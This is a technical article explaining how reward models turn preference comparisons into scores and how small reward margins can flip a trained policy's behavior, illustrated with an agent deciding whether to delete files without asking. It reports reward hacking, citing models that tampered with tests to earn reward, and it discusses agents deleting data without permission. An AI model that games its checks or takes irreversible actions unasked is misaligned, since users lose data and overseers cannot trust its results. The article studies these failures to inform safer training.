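# Near-ties in learned rewards and the behavior they select

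## Learned rewards and reward margins

A reward model is a machine-learning model that gives a numerical score to the behavior of another AI system. Developers usually train it on comparisons in which people, or other AI models, pick the better of two responses to the same request. The reward model learns to score the picked responses higher. The developers then train the other system, called the policy, to produce responses that score well. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives each possible response or action a probability. Lambert's (2025) textbook on the method, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces its fame to the release of ChatGPT. The method is convenient because it needs no formula for good behavior, but the policy learns from an estimate of what the judges would prefer, and the estimate contains errors.

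Such errors matter most when two scores are close together. Suppose a user asks an AI agent to free some disk space. The agent can list the files it would remove and ask before deleting them, or it can delete them without asking. The reward model scores asking at 1.02 and deleting without asking at 1.00. The 0.02 gap could reflect a real difference between the behaviors or chance in how the reward model was trained, and the two scores alone aren't enough to tell which.

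### From comparisons to scores

The usual link between comparisons and scores is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical rule from 1952. It gives every item a positive strength and supposes that a judge picks item A over item B with probability p_A / (p_A + p_B). Writing each strength as e^r, where r is the item's score, turns this into a function of the score difference alone:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

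σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half at zero. The predicted chance that judges prefer A is therefore 50% when the scores are equal, 52.5% when A leads by 0.1, and 88% when A leads by 2. For the disk request, asking leads by 0.02, so the predicted chance that judges choose it is 50.5%.

The scores themselves typically come from a language model with one small addition, a layer that turns the model's internal representation of the prompt and response into a single number. Training adjusts the network so that the choices in the data become as probable as possible. For each comparison, this means reducing the loss

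loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

| Chosen score minus rejected score | Predicted preference for the chosen response | Loss | Strength of the push apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12% | 2.13 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.02 | 50.5% | 0.68 | 0.495 |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 0.64 | 0.475 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 0.12 |

The last column is 1 − σ of the difference, which sets how strongly one comparison pushes the two scores apart. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) likens this to automatic practice on hard examples, since pairs with similar scores get a strong push and pairs already well separated in the right order get almost none. Pairs in the wrong order get an even stronger push. Close scores therefore don't imply that the loss gives close pairs little weight.

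Disagreement among the labels can keep two scores close together. If 525 of 1,000 judges pick A and 475 pick B, their labels push the scores in opposite directions, and the pushes balance when A's score is about 0.1 higher. In general, the best-fitting difference for a single pair is the natural logarithm of the odds that judges choose one response over the other.

Small samples distort reward margins. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists as a limit of the Bradley–Terry model its lack of a category for "equally good", so a judge who sees no difference must still pick. Three indifferent judges cannot split evenly, and if they split two to one, the best-fitting reward difference is log 2, or about 0.69, which corresponds to a 67% preference that none of them holds.

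In practice, a reward model is one network fitted to all the pairs together. *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes the ideal as a separate Bradley–Terry model for every prompt, which the single network replaces. Because the network is shared across prompts, it can score prompts that no judge saw, and the 1.02 and the 1.00 may rest on comparisons about other requests.

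### From scores to a trained policy

Developers seldom let a policy chase the score without restraint. The standard objective subtracts a cost for moving away from the model that training started from, the reference model:

maximize: average r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is the prompt, y the response, π the policy and π_ref the reference model. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and β sets how strongly the policy is penalized for drifting from the reference model. Most implementations of RLHF still used this penalty in 2026, according to Lambert. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives as one reason for the penalty that the reward model is accurate only for responses similar to those it was trained on.

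The objective has an exact solution:

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Under the best policy, a response's probability is proportional to its reference probability times exp(r/β), and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) proves this in a few lines. At the best policy, shifting a little probability from one response to another brings no gain, so the extra reward must equal the extra penalty. It follows that log(π/π_ref) equals r/β plus a constant shared by all responses to the prompt, and exponentiating gives the formula.

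Dividing the formula for one behavior by the formula for the other removes Z(x):

π(ask) / π(delete) = [π_ref(ask) / π_ref(delete)] × exp((r_ask − r_delete)/β)

If a reference model asks first 10% of the time, and asking and deleting are the only two options, then with β = 1 the difference of 0.02 multiplies the odds of asking by 1.02, and the trained agent asks 10.2% of the time. A difference of 2 would multiply the same odds by 7.4 and raise asking to about 45%. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference model. As β approaches zero, the probability concentrates on the highest-scoring response, even if its lead is small.

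No one computes this ideal solution by listing every possible response. Practical algorithms optimize approximations to it, as *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out. The same objective applies when the reward r comes from a checkable result, such as a correct answer in mathematics.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), one of these algorithms, draws several responses to the same prompt and scores them. It divides each score's difference from the group's average by the spread of the group's scores, then makes above-average responses more likely and below-average ones less likely. Best-of-N sampling draws N responses and keeps the one the reward model scores highest, without training the policy.

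### Margins, near-ties and true ties

Under both the Bradley–Terry model and the KL-penalized solution, only the difference between the scores of two competing behaviors matters. The reward margin is the score of the desired behavior minus the score of the undesired one, for the same prompt. It is negative when the reward model ranks the undesired behavior higher. For the disk request, the margin is 0.02 if asking is the desired behavior.

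A near-tie is a margin that is small compared with the error in the learned reward. In a true tie, two behaviors are equally good, however the reward model scores them. Because a true tie does not depend on the reward model, either can occur without the other.

Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) give an example of both mismatches in *Discretizing Reward Models*. The prompt asks for the name of a winner at Wimbledon 2019. Because the tournament has doubles as well as singles champions, six of the eight candidate answers are correct, and all six are equally good. The reward model Skywork V1 gives Novak Djokovic −1.3 and the doubles champion Robert Farah −19.3, a gap of 18 points between two correct answers. It gives Jack Sock, a wrong answer, −18.8, half a point more than Farah. A second reward model, ArmoRM, gives the doubles champion Juan Sebastián Cabal and the wrong answer Martina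 Hingis the same score to three decimals, 0.031.

### What a margin needs beside it

The Wimbledon scores also show that a raw margin means little without the reward model's scale. ArmoRM's scores for the eight names run from 0.031 to 0.084, while Skywork's run from −1.3 down to −21.9. A margin of 0.02 would cover more than a third of ArmoRM's range and about a thousandth of Skywork's. Viswanathan and colleagues accordingly treat gaps as ties within a tolerance of 0.008 for ArmoRM and 3 for Skywork, so a margin of 0.02 counts as a lead on ArmoRM but a tie on Skywork.

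Reward scales differ this much even though the Bradley–Terry formula ties every reward difference to a definite probability. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) analyzes what comparisons can reveal about rewards, given unlimited data. Judges who never make a mistake reveal only which behavior is better, so multiplying every reward by ten would not change their choices. If judges err more often on close pairs, their error rates also show how far apart the rewards are. But this works only if the errors follow the exact pattern the formula assumes, and real datasets are finite.

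A reward margin reflects how consistently judges choose one response over another, not how much is at stake. Judges may all prefer a reply without a typo to one with it, but split evenly over deleting files because half of them didn't notice that the files had no backup. The typo then produces a larger margin than the deletion, even though it is harmless.

When every label favors the same response, no finite margin minimizes the loss, which keeps falling as the scores move apart. Hong and colleagues tracked this in reward models built on two language models of about three billion parameters each, from the Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.2 families. The distance between the internal representations of chosen and rejected responses grew throughout training, while the weights that turn a representation into a score stayed roughly the same size. The final size of the scores therefore depends partly on when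 training stops. Multiplying all rewards and β by ten leaves the ideal policy unchanged, so a margin's effect on the policy also depends on β, which is set outside the reward model.

The comparisons also don't determine the overall level of the scores for a prompt. Adding the same constant to the scores of all responses to that prompt leaves every difference between them unchanged, so scores of 1.02 and 1.00 fit the comparisons exactly as well as 101.02 and 101.00, or −3.98 and −4.00. A positive score is therefore no evidence that a behavior is good. Rafailov and colleagues show that such a shift also leaves the best policy under the KL penalty unchanged, so a developer who uses a single reward model with that penalty can ignore the shift.

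An additive constant in the scores becomes a problem when several reward models are compared. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that if each model's scores are shifted by a different constant, the median or minimum of those scores for a response is meaningless. To fix this, they added a term to the loss that pushes the sum of the two scores in each training pair toward zero.

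The constant cancels in a margin, so a reward model should be judged by its error in the score difference rather than its error in each score. Suppose a second reward model gives asking 6.02 and deleting 6.00. Its scores differ from the original's by five points on each behavior, but its margin is the same. A third model gives asking 0.97 and deleting 1.05. Its scores are within 0.05 of the original's on both behaviors, but it reverses their order.

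Suppose a developer retrains the reward model many times and finds that the margin on the disk request averages 0.02, with a standard deviation of 0.2 from run to run. If the variation follows a bell curve, about 46% of the runs rank deletion first, so 0.02 is a near-tie. If the standard deviation were 0.005, the same margin would be four standard deviations from zero, and the order would almost never change. Even then, the small spread would show only that the runs are consistent, because it doesn't reveal errors they all share, such as one caused by judges who overlooked the missing backup.

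### Three situations behind the disk scores

Close scores on the disk request can arise from quite different facts about the files.

Asking and deleting are truly tied when the folder holds only image previews that the computer rebuilds when it needs them. Asking takes a few seconds of the user's time, deleting makes the computer do a little work later, and a careful judge would have no preference. The ideal margin is zero, and the 0.02 margin is noise. An agent that learns to favor either behavior here has picked up an arbitrary habit, which does no harm in this folder but could if the agent carried it over to another.

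**A large real difference learned as a near-tie.** In this case, the folder holds the only copy of a family's photographs. Asking before deleting it is far better than deleting it without asking, but the reward model scores asking at 1.02 and deleting at 1.00. A test that only counts correct orderings would record a success, because asking scores higher. But at β = 1, an agent that asked one time in ten before training will still delete without asking nearly nine times in ten afterward.

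**A near-tie with the wrong sign.** The photographs are the same, but a retrained reward model scores asking at 1.00 and deleting without asking at 1.02, a margin of −0.02. Training now slightly favors deletion. Best-of-N sampling has a stronger effect. If the samples contain only these two behaviors, it selects deletion whenever at least one sample contains it.

It makes sense to ignore the gap for the image previews, but to widen it for the photographs, or reverse it and then widen it. A developer can't choose between these corrections from the scores alone. They need to know what is in the folder, or what informed judges would say about it.

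## Why a small change in reward can flip the chosen behavior

If retraining the reward model swaps the two disk scores, each score changes by only 0.02. The agent's behavior may also change only slightly, or it may reverse completely. Xu (2025) worked out in *The Policy Cliff* when each outcome occurs for a policy that maximizes its reward exactly, with no penalty for departing from the reference model.

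### Values change gradually

An agent often acts in many steps, so Xu compares actions by their value, which is the immediate reward plus the rewards that follow if every later choice is the best one available. Later rewards count for less because each step of delay multiplies them by the discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 0.9 if it comes one step from now and 0.81 if it comes in two. A reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10.

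If no reward changes by more than ε, no action's value changes by more than ε/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. Xu takes this result from the standard theory of sequential decisions. To derive it, let D be the largest change in any action's value. An action's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next step. The reward changes by at most ε and the discounted value by at most γD, so D ≤ ε + γD, and therefore D ≤ ε/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, no value changes by more than 0.1.

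### The best action can change abruptly

A small change in reward can change which action is best. If asking and deleting have exactly the same value, both are best actions. Raising the reward for deletion by a millionth makes deletion the only best action.

Xu proves that a small enough change in reward cannot add a clearly worse action to the set of best actions. If asking and deleting tie for an agent, for example, such a change will not make it wipe the whole disk. But even an arbitrarily small change can remove an action from the set. The danger is therefore limited to actions that were already at or near the top.

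If every situation has exactly one best action, and still does under all nearby rewards, the best policy varies continuously with the reward. For language models, Xu treats the text so far as the situation and the next token (a word or piece of a word) as the action. Because there is nothing halfway between two tokens, "continuously" here means that a small enough change in reward leaves the best policy unchanged.

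When several actions tie for best, an arbitrarily small change in reward can switch which one the policy chooses. Xu proves this by working backward from values to rewards. The proof adds a small amount ε to the value of one tied action, then computes the rewards that produce the new values. Each action's reward is its value minus the discounted value of the best next step. These rewards differ from the originals by at most ε(1 + γ), so they approach the originals as ε shrinks. Yet for every positive ε, the favored action is the only best one, and a policy that previously chose another tied action has to switch. With γ = 0.9, changing the rewards by no more than 0.0019 is enough to give one action a lead of 0.001.

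Splitting the probability evenly among the best actions doesn't remove the jump. With m tied actions, such a policy gives each a probability of 1/m. After the nudge, the favored action has probability 1. Xu measures the change by total variation distance, the amount of probability one would have to move to turn the old policy into the new one. The favored action already had 1/m, so the distance is 1 − 1/m, however small the nudge. For asking and deleting it is one half, and for ten tied actions it is 0.9.

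### How large a lead is safe

The bound on values also shows how far an action must be ahead to be out of danger. Suppose the best action leads the runner-up by Δ. At worst, a change in reward lowers the leader's value by ε/(1 − γ) and raises the runner-up's by the same amount. The lead therefore shrinks by at most twice that, and the best action cannot change if

Δ > 2ε / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the lead must exceed 0.2, which is twenty times the largest change in any single reward. With γ = 0.99, it must exceed 2.

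This is a worst case, in which the two actions lead to futures that never meet again and every reward falls by ε in one future and rises by ε in the other. If both actions lead to the same situation one step later, any changes after that affect both equally, and a lead of more than 2ε is enough to keep the choice the same. Deleting a folder of image previews is close to this second case because the computer rebuilds them, while deleting the only copy of a family's photographs is closer to the worst case.

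Language models usually get one reward for a whole response, so *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) treats the response as a single action. That amounts to setting γ to zero, so the lead needs to exceed only 2ε, which is 0.02 when ε = 0.01. The disk request has a lead of exactly 0.02, which is not enough, because lowering the score for asking by 0.01 and raising the score for deleting by 0.01 produces a tie.

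Reinforcement-learning researchers know this lead as the action gap. Farahmand's *Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning*, from 2011, contains the same factor of two. If an agent with two available actions knows their values to within ε, it can pick the wrong one only when the gap is 2ε or less. (Here ε is an error in the values themselves, so it already includes any build-up over time.)

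Farahmand was explaining why agents often perform almost perfectly while their value estimates are still poor. Once the error is below half the gap between the values of the best two actions, the agent chooses correctly, and more accuracy would not improve the choice. In a simulated walk along a chain of 500 positions, with γ = 0.95, the value error shrank by about 5% with each round of computation, while the performance loss shrank by about 9%. At those rates, fifty rounds would cut the error to about 8% of its starting value and the loss to under 1%.

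*Increasing the Action Gap* (Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2015) gives an example of a tiny gap between the values of two actions. An agent with an endless supply of cake can repeatedly choose to eat or abstain. Eating cake earns a reward of 1 but has a 50% chance of moving the agent permanently to a bad state. Abstaining earns nothing, but the numbers are set so that it is better overall by just ε. An estimate that is off by ε can then lead the agent to eat cake at every opportunity, which is the worst available policy.

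Bellemare and colleagues widened the gap by changing how they calculated the value of eating cake. The standard calculation assumes that the agent eats cake once and then always abstains. Theirs assumes that an agent which eats cake and finds itself in the same state will eat again. This lowers the value of eating and widens the gap from ε to ε/(1 − γ/2), a factor of about 1.8 when γ = 0.9, without changing which action is best. They added a version of this rule to DQN, a well-known system for learning video games, and the resulting agents clearly outperformed the original on Atari games. The wider gap makes estimation errors less likely to change which action is chosen, including when the reward itself ranks the wrong action first.

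### The disk request at two penalty strengths

When training includes the KL penalty, the probability of each behavior changes gradually with the reward margin instead of jumping, because the exact solution multiplies the reference model's odds by exp(margin/β). If the reference model asks half the time, its odds are even, so the reward margin alone determines which behavior the trained model favors.

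With the original margin of 0.02 and β = 0.05, the exponent is 0.4. The odds of asking are about 1.5 to 1, so the agent asks 60% of the time and deletes without asking 40% of the time. With β = 0.005, the exponent is 4, the odds are about 55 to 1, and the agent asks 98% of the time. Reversing the sign of the margin reverses the odds, so an agent trained with the retrained reward model deletes without asking 60% of the time at β = 0.05 and 98% of the time at β = 0.005.

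| Reward margin | Asks first, β = 1 | Asks first, β = 0.05 | Asks first, β = 0.005 | Asks first, no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.02 | 49.5% | 40% | 2% | 0% |
| −0.002 | 49.95% | 49% | 40% | 0% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | any share is optimal |
| 0.002 | 50.05% | 51% | 60% | 100% |
| 0.02 | 50.5% | 60% | 98% | 100% |

In each column with a penalty, the probability of asking changes smoothly with the margin, but the change gets steeper as β shrinks. To go from asking 10% of the time to asking 90% of the time, the margin has to rise by about 4.4β, which is 0.22 at β = 0.05 and only 0.022 at β = 0.005. A developer can compare this range with the uncertainty in the margin. In the earlier example of repeated retraining, the margin averaged 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.2. At β = 0.005, about 96% of those reward models would produce an agent that takes the same action more than 90% of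 the time, either asking first or deleting without asking.

The reference model's preferences can move the steep part of the slope away from a margin of zero. If the reference model asks only one time in ten, then at β = 0.005 asking needs a reward lead of 0.011 to reach a probability of one half. A behavior that the reference model favors can thus remain the more likely choice even if its reward is slightly lower. Near the new midpoint, the policy is still as sensitive to small changes in reward as before.

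Both values of β are close to ones in use. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) trained image generators with β = 0.01 and image editors with β = 0.02. *PrAg-PO* (2026), a paper on mathematical reasoning, used β = 0.04 in a GRPO run as an example of a strong penalty. The penalty delayed the collapse of training but kept accuracy well below that of the paper's own method, which illustrates why developers don't raise β until near-ties stop mattering. These numbers are only a rough guide because reward scales differ.

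### What a flip costs

When the chosen behavior flips, the average learned reward barely changes. At β = 0.005, the agent trained on the original scores mostly asks, and its average score is 1.0196. The agent trained on the swapped scores mostly deletes without asking, and its average score under its own reward model is also 1.0196. A developer would see both training curves end at the same height. Even under the original reward model, the second agent's average is only 0.019 lower than the first's.

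Now suppose the folder holds the photographs, and that losing them counts as a harm of 100 and asking as zero. The first agent causes an average harm of 1.8 per request, and the second causes 98.2.

Farahmand's theory says that choosing the wrong action loses little when the gap in true value is small, because the two actions are almost equally good. Slides for the paper sum this up as "Not a big deal if we choose the wrong one!" On the disk request, the gap of 0.02 is in *learned* reward. The true gap is 100, so the reward model has understated the difference by 99.98, and the theory doesn't rule out a large loss.

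A tiny difference between one trained reward model and the next determines which action the agent chooses, but how much that choice matters depends on a separate error, the enormous difference between the reward model and the truth. A flip does serious harm only when both errors occur on the same request, as they do with the photographs but not with the image previews.

Xu describes the second error as a missing part of the reward. The true reward is the training reward plus a component that the training reward leaves out, such as whether the files have a backup. If two behaviors tie for the highest training reward, a policy can choose either and still be optimal under that reward. But if it reaches a situation where the missing component favors one behavior and it chooses the other, it is strictly worse under the true reward. According to Xu, models trained only for correct answers often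 ignore instructions about format or length because following them earned no extra reward.

An average can hide an error of 99.98. If a request like this makes up one in ten thousand test cases and the reward model is accurate on all the others, it raises the average error by only about 0.01. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues warn that a reward model can have a low error on its data and still lead to a policy with large regret, meaning a policy that earns much less true reward than the best one. They say this happens mainly because training changes what the policy does, which takes it into situations that the data rarely covered.

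### From the exact optimum to real training

Exact ties are special cases. Ingebrand, Zhang and Topcu (2024), in *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Function Encoders*, illustrate this with an agent on a grid that earns a reward of c times its horizontal position. The agent should go right if c is positive and left if c is negative, so the best policy changes abruptly only at c = 0. They expect that in most problems, small changes in reward make little or no difference except at a few isolated points where the policy jumps. Contrived exceptions are possible, but they report seeing none in practice.

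Their picture fits a reward model with finely graded scores, since two such scores are rarely exactly equal. It fits less well when the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Xu points out that all the ways of reaching a correct answer then earn the same reward, so exact ties are common. Even with graded scores, a near-tie is as fragile as an exact one whenever the usual variation in the reward is larger than the gap between the two scores.

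Small rewards can settle such ties in practice. Xu cites an experiment in which Aggarwal and Welleck gave a model a reward of 1 for a correct answer and subtracted 0.0003 for every token by which the response missed a requested length. A correct answer that was 100 tokens off target lost only 0.03, yet the model learned to keep to the requested length without becoming less accurate. This tie-breaker was deliberate and applied consistently throughout training, but an accidental difference that a reward model repeats on every similar prompt would act the same way.

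A second limit is that the theorems describe a policy that pursues reward alone. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that with a KL penalty there is exactly one best policy, and that it gives some probability to every action the reference model might take. Xu accepts this and describes the penalty as a tie-breaker that favors the policy closest to the reference model. He also proves that a bonus for randomness restores continuity. The penalty protects less as its weight, β, falls, and *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that at a small enough β any advantage in reward outweighs closeness to the reference model. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure toward mode collapse to the goal of maximizing average reward itself. The penalty counteracts that pressure without removing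 it, and developers have to tune it.

When two behaviors earn exactly the same reward, the exact solution under the penalty keeps the reference model's odds between them, so a behavior that was nine times as likely as the other before training is still nine times as likely afterward. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that with a weak penalty, or with equal rewards for all correct answers, the policy that training aims at tends to concentrate on few behaviors.

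Real training also starts from a pretrained model and stops before it reaches any optimum. Rad and colleagues modeled how behavior changes during GRPO training when a grader marks answers 1 or 0 and sometimes makes mistakes. In their model, the direction of change depends on the share of correct answers the grader passes minus the share of wrong answers it passes. This difference is a reward margin, since it equals the average reward of a correct answer minus that of a wrong one. A positive margin eventually eliminates wrong answers, a negative margin eventually eliminates correct ones, and a zero margin favors neither. They tested this prediction by adding artificial errors to the grading while training a three-billion-parameter model to write Python code. Accuracy rose when the margin was positive and fell when it was negative.

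So the sign of the margin determines which behavior training eventually produces, much as in Xu's theorems, while its size mainly determines how quickly. By their estimate, a margin of 0.5 needs roughly twice as many training steps as a perfect grader. If the grader passes 51% of correct answers and 49% of wrong ones, a margin of 0.02, their equation implies that a policy starting from an even split at first changes fifty times more slowly than it would with a perfect grader. A run that stops early may therefore leave the policy hardly changed, which is the best reason to doubt that every reversed near-tie will show up as reversed behavior. The final behavior also depends on where the model starts, because among correct answers with equal rewards, the one it gave most often before training eventually replaces the rest.

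Xu acknowledges that his theory leaves out the training process, but argues that real training makes the problem worse. Each update uses a random sample of the data and an imprecise estimate of which way to move, so training constantly disturbs the policy in small ways. When several behaviors have nearly equal value, these disturbances can keep the policy from settling. Xu suggests that this causes the drift within a run and the differences between runs that developers often see.

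The reply is plausible but unproven. Xu leaves the combined effect of ties and training noise to future work. His training experiments show large shifts after small changes, but they did not isolate this effect. Rad and colleagues fill part of the gap by comparing the randomness from scoring only a few responses per prompt to genetic drift, the chance changes in a small population. They calculate that the typical size of this drift is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of responses. When the margin is zero, only this drift moves the policy, and when the margin is tiny, drift can move the policy some way before the reward has much effect. If Xu is right, repeated runs with the same reward model should disagree more on near-tied prompts than on prompts with wide margins.

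## Where near-ties come from

A reward model can score two behaviors almost equally for at least five reasons. In these five cases, more training data of the same kind mostly makes the estimate of a small margin more precise without making the margin larger. More data can help when the near-tie comes from having too few relevant comparisons. For example, if nearly every judge would want the agent to ask before deleting files, but only a handful of comparisons involve deletion, more comparisons of that sort should widen the margin.

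### Many answers are equally good

If a user asks for a name for a gray cat, one response might suggest Ash and another Smoky. Neither is better, so the ideal margin between their rewards is zero. Xu points out that language often allows several equally valid continuations, and Viswanathan and colleagues argue that most prompts have many equally useful answers.

When people can call a tie, some do. On Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two AI models, ties are most common between closely matched models. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) reports a median tie rate of 21.1% for pairs of models with a small gap in the decisive votes. Some people who voted for a tie may not have looked closely, so the figure isn't the share of answer pairs that were truly equal.

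Discarding ties makes the lead look bigger. Suppose 44 people choose Ash, 36 choose Smoky and 20 call it a tie. Without the ties, Ash wins 55% of the votes, which gives a Bradley–Terry margin of 0.20. Counting each tie as half a vote for each name gives 54% and a margin of 0.16.

Collecting more forced choices should shrink this margin. With n indifferent judges, the best-fitting margin has a standard deviation of about 2/√n, which is 0.2 for 100 judges and 0.02 for 10,000. But judges can share a preference that has nothing to do with quality. Viswanathan and colleagues trace such preferences to personal context, subjective interpretation or bias. If 60% of judges pick Djokovic over Farah as a Wimbledon winner because they have heard of him, the margin will approach 0.41 as more labels are collected, even though both answers are correct.

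### The reward leaves something out

Suppose a user asks for the solution to a math problem in under 50 words. A grader that checks only the final answer gives a reward of 1 to a correct solution whether it has 40 words or 400. It gives the same reward to a lucky guess with an invented justification.

Xu describes how OpenAI's o3-mini models trained against a grader that checked only whether a program passed its tests. Tampering with the tests could earn as much reward as fixing the program, and the rate of attempted cheating reached nearly 80%.

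Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, measured how training affects a skill that the reward doesn't measure. They built a test of 420 math problems with added instructions, such as a word limit, a required keyword or a ban on commas. A program checks whether each response follows them. They then trained the language model Qwen2.5-7B using GRPO and a reward for correct answers only. Its average score on math benchmarks rose from 13.59 to 28.39, while the share of test problems on which it followed all the added instructions fell from 15.95% to 10.48%.

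Xu attributes this to an incomplete reward. The result shows an unrewarded skill eroding, but it doesn't measure a margin, because Fu and colleagues did not compare the rewards of compliant and noncompliant answers to the same problem. The missing reward is also unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the share fell even further, to 7.86%, when Fu and colleagues trained the same model to imitate worked solutions with no reward.

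Response length seems to matter too. Fu and colleagues trained a smaller model on correctness alone, with different limits on how much it could write. With a limit of about 1,000 tokens, the share of problems on which it met every constraint rose from 17.14% to 19.05%. With a limit of about 8,000, it fell to 14.29%. They suspect that long reasoning puts too much text between the instruction and the final answer.

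More math problems with answer keys would not widen the margin between the 40-word and 400-word solutions, since both would still earn 1. To widen it, the developer has to reward the missing property. Fu and colleagues tested a variant with a bonus of 0.1 for putting special markers around the reasoning. Qwen2.5-7B then met all constraints on 14.52% of problems and scored 24.80 in math, so it kept more of its ability to follow constraints but gained less in correctness than without the bonus. The bonus had little effect on two models specialized in mathematics, which isn't surprising, since it doesn't check the user's constraints.

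### Judges disagree

Annotators, the people who label comparisons, often disagree. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines two datasets in which several annotators judged each pair of responses. Annotators diverged on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2. The most frequent cause was length. For example, two responses to a question about whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift were 356 and 53 words long, and annotators differed on which they preferred.

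A 55/45 split gives a Bradley–Terry margin of log(0.55 / 0.45), or about 0.20, whatever the judges were comparing. Suppose 55 of 100 judges prefer a sentence with a comma to the same sentence without it. Another 100 judges compare an agent that archives an old database with an agent that deletes it. Only 55 prefer archiving, because the other 45 didn't notice that no other copy exists. Both margins are about 0.20, so at β = 1 each multiplies the odds of the preferred behavior by about 1.22, even though the other behavior omits a comma in the first case and permanently loses a database in the second.

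In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) make the same argument about choices on which nearly everyone agrees. They argue that correcting an obvious spelling error gets the same margin as correcting dangerous medical advice.

Collecting more labels makes the estimate of the database margin more certain but leaves the margin at 0.20. Sampling error could easily reverse the sign with 100 judgments and almost never would with 10,000, but the reward for archiving is no stronger. Randomly corrupted labels would pull the margin closer to zero, and collecting more of them wouldn't restore it.

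For more than 25,000 pairs of responses, Whitfill and Slocum asked five labelers how much they would pay to replace one response with the other. A model trained on these hypothetical payments predicted held-out payments with 56% less squared error than a model trained on choices alone. We would expect the first model to have some advantage, since it was tested on the same kind of label it was trained on. Payments could separate the comma from the database, but only if the labelers notice that the database has no other copy.

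When judges split evenly between two responses, they may all be guessing, half may firmly prefer one response and half the other, or they may all see a tie and pick one because the form requires it. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that no number of anonymous forced choices can distinguish these cases.

Asking judges to make the same comparison twice shows whether they have firm preferences or are guessing. Judges who guess contradict their own earlier answers as often as they contradict each other, while those with firm preferences disagree only with judges who prefer the other option. Letting judges abstain or call a tie shows how many had no preference. A developer needs both methods, because repeated forced choices look the same whether judges are guessing or see a tie.

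Human judges are only partly consistent. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their judgments after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. Judgments of "slightly better" were so inconsistent that the later tests used only judgments of "much better".

Stated strength therefore carries some information. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) also found this in HelpSteer3, another preference dataset, where an additional annotator was more likely to agree with several others when they agreed with each other and reported strong preferences. But this result can't show whether the gap in quality was larger or the judgments were less noisy.

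Disagreement can shrink a margin only if it reaches the training data. Fang, Han and colleagues note in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) that developers often keep only the majority's choice, which makes a 55/45 split look unanimous.

Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on majority labels from MultiPref. For pairs that most annotators had called a tie, the model gave its favored response a 66% chance of winning on average, compared with 79% for pairs with a clear preference. Training on every annotator's label lowered these figures to 58% and 67%, but the reward gaps were still similar for pairs that divided the annotators and pairs on which they agreed. A developer who looks only for small reward gaps will miss some of the most contested pairs.

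Fang and colleagues instead predict both an average score and a spread for each response. This separates a small difference in quality from a large difference in taste, but comparisons alone can't determine both the average and the spread. A 55% preference fits an average gap of 0.13 with a combined spread of 1 just as well as a gap of 1.3 with a spread of 10. They therefore added rough labels of whether each individual response met a low and a high standard of quality.

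### Rewards for different goals cancel

Some requests put two goals in conflict. One prompt in MultiPref asks which concepts the model would put in a video game about overthrowing the US government. One response refused and the other engaged with the question enthusiastically, and the annotators disagreed about which was better.

Suppose a developer adds a helpfulness reward to a harmlessness reward. The helpfulness reward puts answering 1.50 above refusing, and the harmlessness reward puts refusing 1.48 above answering. If answering is the desired behavior, its total margin is 0.02. Two names for a cat might be separated by the same margin, but here each reward strongly favors a different response. Treating the pair as a true tie would ignore both preferences.

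Summing the rewards cancels their opposing preferences without cancelling their errors. If each reward's difference has an independent error of 0.1, the total has an error of about 0.14, seven times the margin. The sign of the total also depends on the exact weights, and giving harmlessness 2% more weight would reverse it.

Xu analyzes this situation mathematically by combining several rewards into one "effective reward", with weights that can vary from prompt to prompt. When strongly conflicting rewards cancel out, the combined reward can become very sensitive to a change in any one of them. Xu shows that this can destabilize a policy, but not how often it happens in practice.

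Collecting more helpfulness labels and more harmlessness labels would make the estimates of 1.50 and 1.48 more precise, but the total would stay near 0.02. The developer lacks a judgment about how the goals trade off on this request, and existing data may not contain one. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) examines HH-RLHF, a widely used dataset whose comparisons come in separate "helpful" and "harmless" subsets. The type of prompt is therefore correlated with the goal behind the label, and the data give a reward model little evidence of how to apply one goal to prompts collected for the other. Comparisons in which judges weigh both goals on borderline requests could widen the margin, and so could a rule about which goal takes priority.

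### The comparisons never isolate the feature that matters

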